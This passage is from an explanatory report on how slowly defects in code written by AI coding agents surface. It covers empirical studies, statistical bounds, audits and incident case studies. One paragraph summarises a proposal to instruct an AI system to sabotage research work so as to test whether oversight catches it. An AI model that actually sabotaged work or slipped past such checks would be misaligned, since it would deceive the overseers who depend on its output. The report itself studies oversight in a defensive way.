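They then repeated the corrective-maintenance comparison on their own data. The hazard ratio for agent-written code was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords, which suggests fewer fixes than in human-written code, but 1.37 with language-model labels, which suggests more. Neither result was statistically significant, so chance could explain both.

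After correcting for the language models' errors, they estimated that about 24 percent of the commits that changed code were fixes, whether the code came from a supervised agent, from Devin or from a person. They concluded that their data do not show that agent-written code needs more or fewer defect fixes than human-written code.

This weakens the finding from the 182 projects but does not overturn it. Xia and Miller used more elaborate rules, and their labels agreed with one researcher's at 0.94 in a check of 100 commits. That check was small and relied on one person, and the score is higher than two people usually reach on such a task. The finding would be more convincing if it held with a second classification method.

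### Tracing defects back to agents

In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, taken from the same popular Python projects and the same periods. They searched commit messages for words such as "bug", "crash" and "fix" to find bug fixes, then used the SZZ algorithm to trace the fixes back to the commits that had introduced the bugs.

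The study divided each project's history with agents into four equal periods. In every period, agent pull requests were less likely than human ones to contain a commit that SZZ identified as introducing a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period (p = 0.021), and even then it was negligible.

These results are only partly reassuring, because SZZ makes many mistakes. In an earlier test by Rosa and colleagues, the version used here found 67 percent of the commits that introduced bugs, but only 39 percent of the commits it flagged had introduced one. Suppose that 20 percent of agent pull requests and 10 percent of human ones introduced a bug, and that SZZ flags two-thirds of those and 18 percent of the rest. It would flag about 28 percent of agent pull requests and 23 percent of human ones, so the agents' rate would appear about a fifth higher when it was actually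 twice as high.

The comparison may also favour the agents because of the kind of work they were given. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers most often used agents for documentation, dependency management (keeping track of outside components) and testing, and a change to documentation cannot make a program crash. The researchers matched pull requests by project and period but not by task, whereas Xia and Miller allowed for the kind of file.

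The share of agent pull requests blamed for bugs also fell between the second and third periods. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that agents had improved or that developers had learned to check their work better. A simpler explanation is that people had less time to find bugs in the later pull requests, some of which may have been only weeks old when the data ended on 20 November 2025.

Rahman and colleagues report a contrasting result from a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, which tracked whether a verified fix to the same file followed within 30 days of a pull request. The odds of such a fix were 62 percent higher for agents' pull requests than for people's. If 10 percent of human pull requests needed one, about 15 percent of agents' would. Of the fixes that followed agents' pull requests, 70 percent came from the same agent that had written the pull request.

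The conflicting results may partly reflect how each comparison identifies a fix.

| Comparison | How it identifies fixes | Agent code relative to human code |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, first version | Mainly keywords | 0.68 times the rate, not significant |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Keywords, then SZZ | Similar or slightly fewer bugs |
| Rahman and colleagues, second version | Language models | 1.37 times the rate, not significant |
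| Xia and Miller | Detailed rules, with a language model for unclear cases | 1.49 times the rate |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Checks by a language model and people | 1.62 times the odds |

The comparisons that identify fixes more carefully tend to find more of them in agent-written code, so a modest increase in early fixes is more likely than not. But the comparisons also differ in their projects, time limits and units, and two of the five estimates could easily be due to chance.

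### Warnings that stay in the code

Static analysis can find problems before anyone runs into them. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) analysed about 302,600 commits by AI coding tools in 6,299 GitHub projects. They ran static-analysis tools on the code as it stood just before and just after each commit. They counted a warning as new if it appeared only in the later version and concerned a line the commit had changed.

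The researchers found 484,366 such issues. Depending on the tool, between 7.5 and 14.8 percent of commits introduced at least one. Of the issues they could track, 22.7 percent were still in the latest versions of the projects.

The researchers classed 89.3 percent of these issues as code smells, which are signs that code may be hard to maintain, not that it behaves wrongly. The other 10.7 percent, or roughly 52,000, concerned correctness or security. Even a security warning may not describe a real danger. In the hysteria2 project, Copilot wrote a line that ran a system command in a way that can let attackers add their own commands. This command was fixed text with no user input, so attackers could not add anything to it, but a later commit replaced the line anyway.

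The 22.7 percent is not a discovery rate either. It combines issues of very different ages, and one that an agent introduced the day before the final check had almost no chance to disappear. Developers may never have noticed an issue that did disappear, since they could have deleted the whole file for another reason. The analysis also covers only commits by AI tools, so it cannot show whether warnings in human-written code last as long.

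Xia and Miller found that, for the same amount of changed source code, agents introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings as people and 1.51 times as many severe ones. Agents also introduced 1.10 times as many warnings about outside components with known vulnerabilities. These differences are statistically clearer than the difference in bug fixes, but warnings are less direct evidence of actual failures than bug fixes are.

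### A failure with known dates

We can measure how long an individual defect took to discover if somebody records who wrote the faulty code, when it entered the project and when it failed. Liu and colleagues describe one such case in librealsense, Intel's software for its depth cameras. Copilot replaced a number in a Python program with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the program would stop with an error whenever it reached that line. A maintainer committed the missing definition more than three weeks later.

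The faulty program was a performance test, and the message on the repair refers to a weekly series of tests. A mistake in such a program can stay hidden for several days because nobody has run it, so the delay does not show that the mistake was subtle. The three weeks are also counted up to the repair, and someone may have found the mistake sooner. The test was not part of the software that customers ran, so this was not a production failure.

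### What a year of follow-up cannot show

In the Linux kernel, 43 percent of known bugs lasted more than a year. If defects in agent-written code behave similarly, current studies have missed a large share of them. The study by Xia and Miller ended in May 2026, so code merged that April could contribute at most two months of data.

Comparing early fixes can even give the wrong impression of which code has more hidden defects. In the two-group model of kernel bugs, easy defects last 0.45 years on average and hard ones 4.12 years. An example based on this model has two imaginary agents, one that introduces twice as many hard defects as people do and another that introduces twice as many easy ones.

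| | Human code | Agent with more hard defects | Agent with more easy defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy defects at merge | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| Hard defects at merge | 45 | 90 | 45 |
| Fixed within 180 days | 42 | 47 | 78 |
| Early fixes relative to human code | – | 1.1 times | 1.9 times |
| Still in the code after two years | 28 | 56 | 29 |

After 180 days, the agent with more easy defects looks much worse. After two years, its code has hardly more defects than the human code, while the other agent's code (second column) has twice as many. A study as uncertain as those available could easily miss the second agent's early difference of 1.1 times and report that it was no worse than people.

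Nobody knows which of these imaginary agents is closer to real ones. Real agents' code might contain many obvious mistakes that a first run exposes, or it might pass every test it is given and fail mainly in unusual conditions, which would leave more hard defects. The early fixes in the 182 projects fit the first possibility but do not rule out the second.

A year is also too short to reveal some defects that appear only under rare conditions. A program that prepares annual accounts may run only once in that time, and a mistake in handling leap years may not show up. The results may not apply to companies' internal software, which has fewer users.

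Longer studies will have a different weakness, because developers will have long since replaced the agents being studied. A study that follows code from 2025 for five years will not finish until 2030. Researchers can learn about late defects only from old code, but people who supervise agents need to know about the code that agents are writing now.

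## How much does a coding agent's clean record prove when defects surface late?

A clean record proves little in its first months. If an agent's defects surface as slowly as those in the Linux kernel, 1,000 changes merged over 30 days with no known defect provide about as much evidence as 52 changes whose outcomes are fully known. If people found defects after two weeks on average, the same record would be equivalent to about 590. Nobody has measured how long defects in agent-written code take to surface.

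### How many defects are hidden at once

Suppose a company's agents introduce ten defects a week, or 520 a year, and these surface at the pace of the two-group model of kernel bugs, in which easy defects last 0.45 years on average and hard ones 4.12 years. The model describes how long bugs take to be fixed, so it only roughly approximates how long agents' defects take to be found.

With a mean of 2.1 years, the 520 defects from one year will spend about 1,090 years in hiding between them. In the same year, each defect in the hidden stock adds one year of hiding. If the rate of introduction stays constant, the stock therefore grows until it holds about 1,090 defects:

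hidden defects = defects introduced per year × mean latency in years

This is Little's law, from the mathematics of queues. In this example, hard defects make up 45 percent of the defects introduced but 88 percent of those hidden in the long run.

The stock takes many years to level off.

| Years since the agents started | Introduced | Found | Still hidden | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 198 | 322 | 38% |
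| 2 | 1,040 | 542 | 498 | 52% |
| 5 | 2,600 | 1,794 | 806 | 69% |
| 10 | 5,200 | 4,192 | 1,008 | 81% |

After the first year, other defects remain hidden beyond the 198 the company knows of, though it could easily mistake those for the total. The number of hidden defects will more than triple, even if the agents' code never gets worse.

Qu found that 60 percent of the kernel bugs that developers fixed in 2024 and 2025 were from the previous two years. The other 40 percent were older. A company whose coding agents started a year ago can't yet have received any reports of bugs that old in the agents' code.

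### Growth hides more

The amount of code that agents write is rarely constant. If it doubles every six months and the code's quality stays the same, half of the defects introduced so far are less than six months old, and most of those have had little time to surface.

For a group of defects with a constant discovery rate and a mean latency of *m* years, the share found under sustained growth is 1/(1 + *gm*), where *g* is the growth rate, or 0.693 divided by the doubling time in years. Doubling every six months gives a *g* of 1.386.

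| Doubling time | Easy defects found | Hard defects found | All defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 76% | 26% | 54% |
| 6 months | 62% | 15% | 41% |
| 3 months | 45% | 8% | 28% |

If output were constant, the share of defects found would keep rising toward 100 percent, but under sustained growth it stays at the level in the table for as long as the growth lasts.

Growth can also make agents seem to improve. Suppose agents have long introduced ten defects a week at constant output, and people now find ten a week. Output then starts doubling every six months. After a year, the agents merge four times as many changes and introduce 40 defects a week, but people find only about 19. Known defects per merged change have fallen by about half, although the agents still introduce as many defects per change as before.

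A manager who watches that ratio might decide the agents need less supervision. If the company then also tests and monitors its merged code less, the record will look even better. Suppose output is constant again and the cut halves the rate at which people find each hidden defect. Discoveries immediately drop from ten a week to five, and return to ten only as the number of hidden defects doubles from about 1,090 to about 2,190.

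Counting, for each month's changes, only the defects found within 90 days of merging would avoid the distortion from growth, but it would not correct for a change in how hard people look for defects.

### The rule of three

A record without a single known defect still allows some defects, and statistics can put an upper bound on them. Suppose that a fraction *p* of an agent's changes contain a defect and that every defect shows itself at once. The probability that *n* independent changes are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, which deals with small medical trials, gives the exact solution:

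*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. For 1,000 clean changes the bound is 0.3 percent. If more than 3 in 1,000 changes were defective, the chance of all 1,000 being clean would be less than 5 percent.

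That calculation treats a change merged yesterday as if it had already passed every test that time could bring. A more realistic version counts each change only in proportion to the detected share at its age, meaning the probability that people would already know about a defect in it:

1. Work out the age of each change.
2. Look up the detected share for that age. In the two-group model, it is 0.4 percent after one day, 5 percent after 15 days and 10 percent after 30 days.
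3. Add up these shares to get the number of effective trials.
4. Divide 3 by that number.

For 1,000 changes spread evenly over 30 days, the sum is about 52. The bound rises from 0.3 to 5.8 percent, so as many as 58 of the changes could be defective. If 30 were defective, there would be about a one in five chance that nobody had found any of them by the end of the month.

The bound depends heavily on the assumed delay. The next table follows the same 1,000 changes over time, assuming nobody finds a defect in them. It compares three assumptions about delay: kernel-like delays, a mean latency of two weeks, and the 4.1 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for vulnerabilities.

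| Time since the first change | Mean of two weeks | Two-group model (2.1 years) | Vulnerabilities (4.1 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.5% | 5.8% | 30% |
| 3 months more | 0.3% | 1.0% | 4.4% |
| 1 year more | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 5 years more | 0.3% | 0.35% | 0.4% |

On day 30, the bound could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 percent. The clean record doesn't help in choosing between the columns, because it contains no discoveries and therefore no discovery dates from which to estimate a delay.

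Doctors who test new cancer treatments have a similar problem, because some side effects appear months later. *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* describes a head and neck cancer trial in which a patient without serious side effects counts as 60 percent of a full observation after 8 weeks, 80 percent after 12 weeks and 100 percent only after a year. These weights are assumptions too. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* found that 33 of 61 trials using this method assumed that side effects were equally likely at any time during the observation period. So few side effects occurred that this assumption was difficult to check.

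The same weighting works when some defects are known. If people have found five defects in the 1,000 changes by day 30, the apparent defect rate is 0.5 percent. Dividing 5 by 52 instead gives a rate of almost 10 percent, or about 97 defective changes, of which about 92 have not been found yet.

An agent's record also depends on how carefully people look for defects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) notes that medical studies that actively search for side effects report substantially more of them than studies that wait for patients to mention them. Likewise, an agent at a company with few tests and no monitoring may have a cleaner record than the same agent at a more careful company.

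### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, and the share that developers merged fell only slightly. By then, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI.

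Human supervision declined over the same period. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviews increased from about 19 to 84 percent.

Despite all this, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work stayed flat or fell slightly, but the absolute numbers are less reassuring. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, adoption had raised a developer's total pull requests 1.8 times, reverts 1.4 times and bug fixes 2.6 times, so bug fixes grew faster than the work as a whole. Without access to the company's bug tracker, the researchers could not tell whether developers were repairing new AI-written code or clearing old defects. AI tools also write more regular titles, which makes their bug fixes easier to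 recognise and may account for some of the measured increase.

To test for early rework more directly, the researchers checked whether each merged pull request's author opened a bug fix in the same repository within 7 or 14 days. Busy developers open more pull requests of every kind, so the researchers compared these bug fixes with follow-up work on new features. After an AI-written pull request, bug fixes increased by 0.3 percentage points more than feature work did within 7 days and by 0.6 points more within 14, but chance could easily explain both differences.

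Such a test can detect mistakes that cause failures almost immediately, such as a page that no longer loads or a change that stops a colleague's program from running. A large rise in these would probably have shown up. The test would miss nearly all other defects if they surface as they do in the kernel model, where people find only 5 percent within 14 days. At that rate, if AI had put an extra defect into every tenth pull request, follow-up fixes within 14 days would have risen by about half a percentage point. That is too small to rule out, because the published significance level implies that the data are compatible with a rise of up to about 3 points.

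He and colleagues call their measures "short-horizon proxies" and claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality, which is a fair reading. The result only weakly supports cutting supervision further, because defects missed as human review declined may not have surfaced by April 2026.

### When many changes share one mistake

The rule of three assumes that changes succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful when one model has written all of them. An agent that mishandles yen in the refund function, for example, may make the same mistake in several other programs, and all of them would fail once the shop began to sell in yen.

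In an extreme case, the 1,000 changes fall into 100 groups of ten, and the changes in each group either all contain the same mistake or all lack it. If a single trigger exposes all ten, the record contains 100 independent trials instead of 1,000. With kernel-like delays, these count as only about five effective trials by day 30, and the bound rises from 5.8 to 58 percent. Real changes are surely less alike than this, but any similarity of this kind makes a clean record weaker evidence.

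One advantage of shared mistakes is that once somebody finds one copy, developers can search for the others, so a single discovery may reveal ten defects.

There is some evidence that different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. Such agreement was substantially more common when the models shared a developer or underlying architecture, and when both were more accurate. The main tests used multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect may differ for code.

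In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI reviewers find known bugs. One change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, contained an incorrect condition, although a code comment and the change's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. Every model in the comparison approved the change. If a company has several models check each other's work, they may therefore all miss the same bug.

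### Models replaced before their defects surface

By the time a model has a long record, developers have usually moved on to another. Three new Claude models came out during the study by He and colleagues: Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company's usage logs did not record which model a developer was using, so the researchers could not separate the effects of the three. No one could use those logs to trace a defect discovered in 2028 to the model that wrote it.

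Suppose a company uses an AI model to write code for three months and then replaces it. Under the two-group model, people will have found only 14 percent of the defects in that code by the day of the switch. They will have found half about seven months later, when two or three newer AI models may be available. The old code stays in use, so its defects still matter, but the company is now deciding how to supervise a different AI model.

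The old model's record is still partial evidence about the new model, especially if models from one developer tend to make similar mistakes. But a model that is better overall can be worse at particular tasks. When Yang and colleagues compared AI reviewers, some switches to a new model increased the total number of bugs caught but also led the new model to miss bugs that the old one had caught, with a regression rate of 8.9 percent. For switches to Claude Opus 5, the rate was at most 1.2 percent. These figures are for reviewing code, and the rates for writing code could be different.

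A company can at least record the exact model with every commit and start a new count of effective trials for each model. Pooling the counts into one long clean record would hide that the newest model has almost no history.

### Auditing a random sample

Waiting needs no extra work, but the company has to leave possible defects in place while it waits. It can get an answer sooner by choosing some changes at random and examining them closely. If the audit finds nothing, the upper bound is

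3 ÷ (number of changes audited × probability that the audit finds a defect that is there)

The study by Yang and colleagues gives an idea of this probability for AI reviewers. The researchers collected bugs that people had found, traced each to the pull request containing it, and gave that pull request to AI reviewers without telling them it had a bug. They built 1,000 such tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large codebases at one company. Claude Opus 5 did best on the open-source tasks. In its first five comments, it identified 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2 percent of those that people found only afterward.

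With a detection probability of 64.2 percent, an audit of 100 random changes that finds no defect gives a bound of 4.7 percent. That is lower than the 5.8 percent from watching all 1,000 changes for a month with kernel-like delays, and it needs no assumption about latency. Finding no defect in an audit of 500 changes would lower the bound to 0.9 percent.

However, 64.2 percent is probably too optimistic for defects that are still hidden, because the test included only bugs that somebody eventually found. Qu's detection program, which flagged 92 percent of the faulty kernel commits in a test on 2024 data, has the same limitation. She warns that it learned only from known bugs and may miss new patterns.

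AI reviewers also performed up to 25.5 percent worse on the company's private code. The bug was visible in the changed lines alone in 46 percent of the open-source tasks but only 23 percent of the company's. A mistake like the one in the refund function can't be seen from the changed lines alone. If the audit detects only 40 percent of defects, the bound for 100 clean changes is 7.5 percent.

The AI part of such an audit is cheap, at about $3.40 per change for the harder open-source tasks. But the AI reviewer made almost seven comments per change, so people would have to check nearly 700 comments for 100 changes.

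The changes to examine have to be chosen at random. Examining only large or suspicious ones would probably reveal more defects, but it would not put a bound on the defects in the rest.

Auditing old changes can also show how slowly defects surface. Suppose auditors examine 200 changes from a year ago without looking at the bug tracker. They find 12 defects, five of which are already in the tracker. This suggests that people had found about 42 percent of the defects within a year, compared with 59 percent in the two-group model. With only 12 defects, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 72 percent. The estimate will be too high if users and auditors tend to notice the same defects. Still, it comes from the company's own code instead of the Linux kernel.

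### Planting known defects

An audit's result depends on how many defects the auditors miss. To measure this, a company can add known mistakes to copies of some changes and mix them in with the real ones. If reviewers who don't know about the test find 13 of 20 planted mistakes, their detection probability is about 65 percent. With only 20 planted mistakes, the true probability could be as low as 41 percent, so the company should use a value near that for a cautious bound.

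A company can plant defects to test automatic checks and monitoring as well as reviewers, and get results within days. The results cannot show how many defects an agent introduces, because the company decided how many to plant. The company also has to keep the planted defects out of the software that customers use.

The main difficulty is making the planted mistakes realistic. A developer who invents a mistake already understands it, whereas many real defects come from something nobody thought of. Old bugs from the same program are better, and Yang and colleagues recommend that teams build tests from their own bug history. But these are still bugs that somebody found, so the measured detection probability is likely too high for the hardest defects.

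*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a similar test for companies that use AI to develop new AI models. Chan and colleagues, who proposed it, suggest instructing an AI system to sabotage research work and seeing whether the company's usual oversight catches it. They also suggest tracking the defect rate and the time to discovery by severity, although they acknowledge that these figures lag behind events. Bodkin and colleagues object that the proposal sets no clear point at which a company must stop.

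Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select pieces of work and question the people responsible, who must explain them without help from AI. If nobody can explain a piece, work on it stops until somebody understands it. The audit gives a result the same day, but it tests whether people understand the work, not whether the work is correct. A developer who wrongly believes that all currencies have cents could still explain every line of the refund function.

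A company that reduces supervision can keep collecting some of this evidence. If people still review a random tenth of an agent's changes, 1,000 changes a month yield 100 audited ones, including some from every new model. A company that stops reviewing altogether loses this evidence, along with its quickest way of noticing that the agent has become worse. Yang and colleagues think the evidence so far supports merging without human review only for narrow changes with minor consequences.

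## When is it worth paying to find a defect early?

An early check is worth paying for when it costs less than the average loss it prevents. Savings in repair effort rarely justify a careful review of every change, because most measured differences between early and late repairs are small. But the damage a review prevents can be worth many times what the review costs. That damage depends more on what happens when the defect causes a failure than on how long the defect stays hidden.

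### The total cost of a late discovery

Finding a defect late can mean more repair effort, damage from failures, and the work of correcting affected data and getting the fix to everyone who runs the program.

In the refund example, yen refunds went wrong from 20 November 2021 until the shop installed the fix on 31 January 2022. Suppose the shop made 60 yen refunds in that time, each takes 15 minutes to correct, and complaints and lost trade cost as much as six hours of a developer's pay.

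| Cost in working hours | Found before the merge | Found in January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Repair effort | 1 | 8 |
| Damage | 0 | 6 |
| Clean-up of 60 refunds | 0 | 15 |
| Deployment of the fix | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 30 |

Finding the defect before the merge would have saved 29 hours, but only 7 of those hours are repair effort. Most of the other 22 built up in the last 72 days. If the accountant had noticed the first wrong refund one day after it was made and the shop had installed a fix at once, the clean-up would have taken 15 minutes, even though the defect was already 629 days old.

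### Damage depends on unrecognised failures

If people recognise each failure with probability *q*, and a recognised failure leads to discovery, the average number of failures up to discovery is 1/*q*. This number doesn't depend on how often the defect fails. The shop's two other defects show the effect, assuming that each takes a week to repair after discovery.

| | Voucher defect | Double payment |
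|---|---|---|
| Failures that someone recognises | 1 in 3 | 1 in 10 |
| Mean wait until discovery | 18 hours | 13.7 years |
| Mean number of failures until discovery | 3 | 10 |
| Further failures during the repair | 28 | 0.01 |
| Total failures | 31 | 10 |

The double payment defect stays hidden more than 6,000 times as long as the voucher defect but causes only a third as many failures. For the voucher defect, the shop would gain most from a faster repair. A faster repair would barely help with the double payment defect, so the shop would have to prevent it or get better at recognising its failures.

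The total damage also depends on how much harm each failure does. A wrong voucher refund may cost a few euros, but a single failure in a trading system can ruin a company.

### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012, about 45 minutes of faulty trading cost the American stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to an old routine called Power Peg. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

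Knight's Power Peg routine divided a customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the market. A counter stopped it once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using the routine in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left nothing to stop Power Peg once an order was complete. Knight did not retest the routine after the change.

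In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the programme started on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg. Knight's system made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

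Staff had a chance to prevent this. From 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but the company had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. When it opened, senior staff noticed the growing positions but could not quickly find the source. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

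### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike sells a program that watches computers for signs of attack. In version 7.11 for Windows, released in February 2024, one part of the program was written to take 21 inputs, but another part supplied only 20.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why tests missed the mismatch. The test data and the first few updates that customers received accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never tried to read it. A separate checking tool approved later updates because it was also written as if the program would supply 21 inputs.

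According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released an update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 that required a particular value in the 21st position. The program tried to read that value, which did not exist, and Windows crashed. Customers had been running software with this defect for about five months, but its failures were obvious as soon as they began.

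CrowdStrike developed a patch the same day that checks the number of inputs when its developers build the program, but recovery took much longer. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, the number of Windows installations online was about 99 percent of what it had been the week before the crash. That number normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

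The technology company Fujitsu supplies Horizon, the accounting system in British post office branches. Its errors could make a branch appear short of money when it was not. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew this before the Post Office began to install the system in 1999. Postmasters, who run the branches, started to complain almost immediately.

The Post Office continued to insist that Horizon's data were accurate, and it used them to prosecute postmasters in England and Wales until 2013. The Inquiry concluded that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that the Post Office had held many thousands responsible for losses that never occurred. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, claimants had received about £1,731 million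 in compensation by 30 September 2026. That sum covers the whole scandal, so nobody can assign a share of it to a particular defect.

Some Horizon defects did much more harm than others. *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019), the judge's list in a court case brought by postmasters, has 29 entries, several of which could not affect branch accounts. Another entry, the Dalmellington bug, could record the same delivery of cash several times. In the incident that exposed it, a postmaster tried to transfer £8,000 and the system recorded £32,000.

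The High Court (2019) found that this bug was present for five years before anyone identified it. Fujitsu later counted 112 possible incidents between 2010 and 2015, but its specialist support team had received only one call about them. To an outsider, the result looked exactly like a user's mistake. The Post Office or the postmaster had corrected 108 of the 112 at the time, and on the evidence before the court, no postmaster ended up paying for a shortfall the bug caused.

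### Hiding time and loss

| Case | In use before the first known failure | From first failure to recognition | From recognition to the end of the failures | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | About 7 years | Minutes | About 45 minutes | More than $460 million |
| CrowdStrike | About 5 months | Almost none | About 10 days for 99% of installations | Customers' computers out of service |
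| Dalmellington bug | Almost none | More than 5 years | About 3 months | No lasting shortfall for postmasters |
| Horizon as a whole | Almost none | Almost none for postmasters, decades for the Post Office | Defects still appeared in 2017 | £1,731 million in compensation, wrongful convictions |

The losses are not proportional to how long the defects stayed hidden. Knight's defect was harmless for seven years and then cost about $10 million a minute. The Dalmellington bug caused repeated errors for five years, but the postmasters' own corrections and a routine comparison of cash records fixed nearly all of them.

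Finding a defect early reduces damage only if somebody acts on it. In the Horizon case as a whole, people detected the problem early, but the organisation responsible rejected their reports. More testing would have prevented some false shortfalls, but most of the harm to postmasters came from what the Post Office did with the figures.

All of these cases are well known because they went badly wrong, so they don't show how often a hidden defect leads to such losses.

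### Getting the fix to users

The cost of deploying a fix depends mostly on where the program runs. A company that runs a web service can install the fix on its own servers, often within minutes, and every customer then uses the corrected version.

A maker of embedded devices (machines with built-in software, such as heating controllers or medical pumps) may be able to update the software only by recalling the devices or visiting each customer. Connecting the devices to the internet removes the cost of recalls and visits, but Derek Jones, in a comment on The Shape of Code, thinks it also tempts companies to ship software before they have fully tested it. Another commenter adds that a secure update system costs money to develop.

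If a company has sold 2,000 heating controllers with no internet connection, and a technician needs an hour to update each one, a one-hour correction takes 2,001 hours of work in total. On a web service, the same correction might take little more than an hour.

The CrowdStrike case falls between the two. CrowdStrike could update its customers' computers quickly, so a faulty update could also reach them quickly. Once a computer has crashed, it may be unable to receive the repair the same way.

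Organisations can also be slow to deploy a fix even when technology is not the obstacle. One Horizon defect reused old figures once a year and affected 14 branches, one of which appeared to have lost £9,799.88. In the first year, two branches reported wrong amounts to the Post Office, which wrote off the differences without asking Fujitsu to investigate. Fujitsu received a branch's report in February 2013 and its engineers found the cause in three days, but the fix did not reach all branches until the end of October.

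### The decision rule

Review pays when

cost of review per change < *p* × *d* × *A*

where *p* is the probability that the change contains a defect, *d* is the probability that the review finds it, and *A* is the average cost avoided by finding it then instead of later.

Suppose reviewing a change takes 15 minutes, 5 percent of changes contain a defect, and reviewers find half of those defects. Reviewing 40 changes then takes 10 hours and finds one defect on average. Review therefore saves time overall only if finding that defect early avoids more than 10 hours of later work.

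| Cost avoided per defect found | Average saving per change | Worth 15 minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 hours (repair difference reported by NASA's Johnson Space Center) | 27 seconds | No |
| 4 hours (a one-hour fix that would later take five) | 6 minutes | No |
| 10 hours | 15 minutes | Breaks even |
| 29 hours (the refund defect) | 44 minutes | Yes |
| 99 hours (a one-hour fix that would later take 100) | 2.5 hours | Yes |

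The argument about Boehm's curve matters here because a hundredfold rise in the effort of repairing defects found late could justify reviewing every change. Published measurements of ordinary projects suggest that the rise is usually less than fivefold. If that is right, a team needs another reason to review every change.

The damage defects cause can justify review even when late repairs take no longer than early ones. Suppose 499 of every 500 defects do no harm and one causes losses worth 10,000 hours of pay. The average loss is then 20 hours of pay per defect, twice the break-even value. But reviewers would prevent such a loss only once in 20,000 changes, so a team could review every change for years without seeing the benefit and wrongly conclude that review was a waste of time.

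The same rule applies to checks other than code review. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a second look at Knight's installation could have identified the server that was missed. At $100 an hour, Knight's loss was equivalent to 4.6 million hours of work. If one installation in 10,000 would otherwise lead to such a loss, and a second person caught half of those mistakes, each check would save the equivalent of 230 hours on average. Both probabilities are invented, but even if the true risk were a hundred times smaller, a check that took less than about two hours would still be worthwhile.

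Three cautions apply to the inputs:

- *A* is the difference from what would otherwise have happened. If an automatic test would catch the defect ten minutes after the merge, review avoids almost nothing.
- Multiplying averages assumes that reviewers are as likely to find expensive defects as cheap ones. If they mostly notice mistakes that users would report within hours, the rule makes review look too valuable.
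- The cost of review includes the value lost while a finished change waits for a reviewer. A security fix that waits two days leaves users exposed for two more days.

### What cheap repair by agents changes

Coding agents can both write new code and repair existing code. If they cut repair effort to a tenth, both before and after the merge, only the first row of the next table changes for the refund defect.

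| Part of the cost avoided (hours) | People repair | Agents repair |
|---|---|---|
| Extra repair effort | 7 | 0.7 |
| Damage | 6 | 6 |
| Clean-up | 15 | 15 |
| Deployment | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 29 | 22.7 |

Early discovery is still worth more than twice the break-even value of 10 hours. But if a defect does no damage and would take 12 hours longer to repair late, using agents reduces that difference to 1.2 hours, so a 15-minute review is no longer worth the time.

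A tenfold saving may be optimistic, because an agent's repair can fail and a developer has to check it. If each check takes 20 minutes and half of the attempts work, a successful repair takes 40 minutes of the developer's time on average, however cheap the agent is. The success rate varies greatly with the task and was very low for the kernel bugs that Bai and colleagues tested.

Faster repairs can reduce the damage that occurs after discovery. If an agent repaired the voucher defect in an hour instead of a week, the shop would make less than one further wrong refund instead of 28. But faster repairs can't prevent failures that happen before discovery, and nearly all of the double-payment failures happen then. Agents might also make the clean-up cheaper by writing programs that correct damaged records, but they can't recover a deleted file that has no copy.

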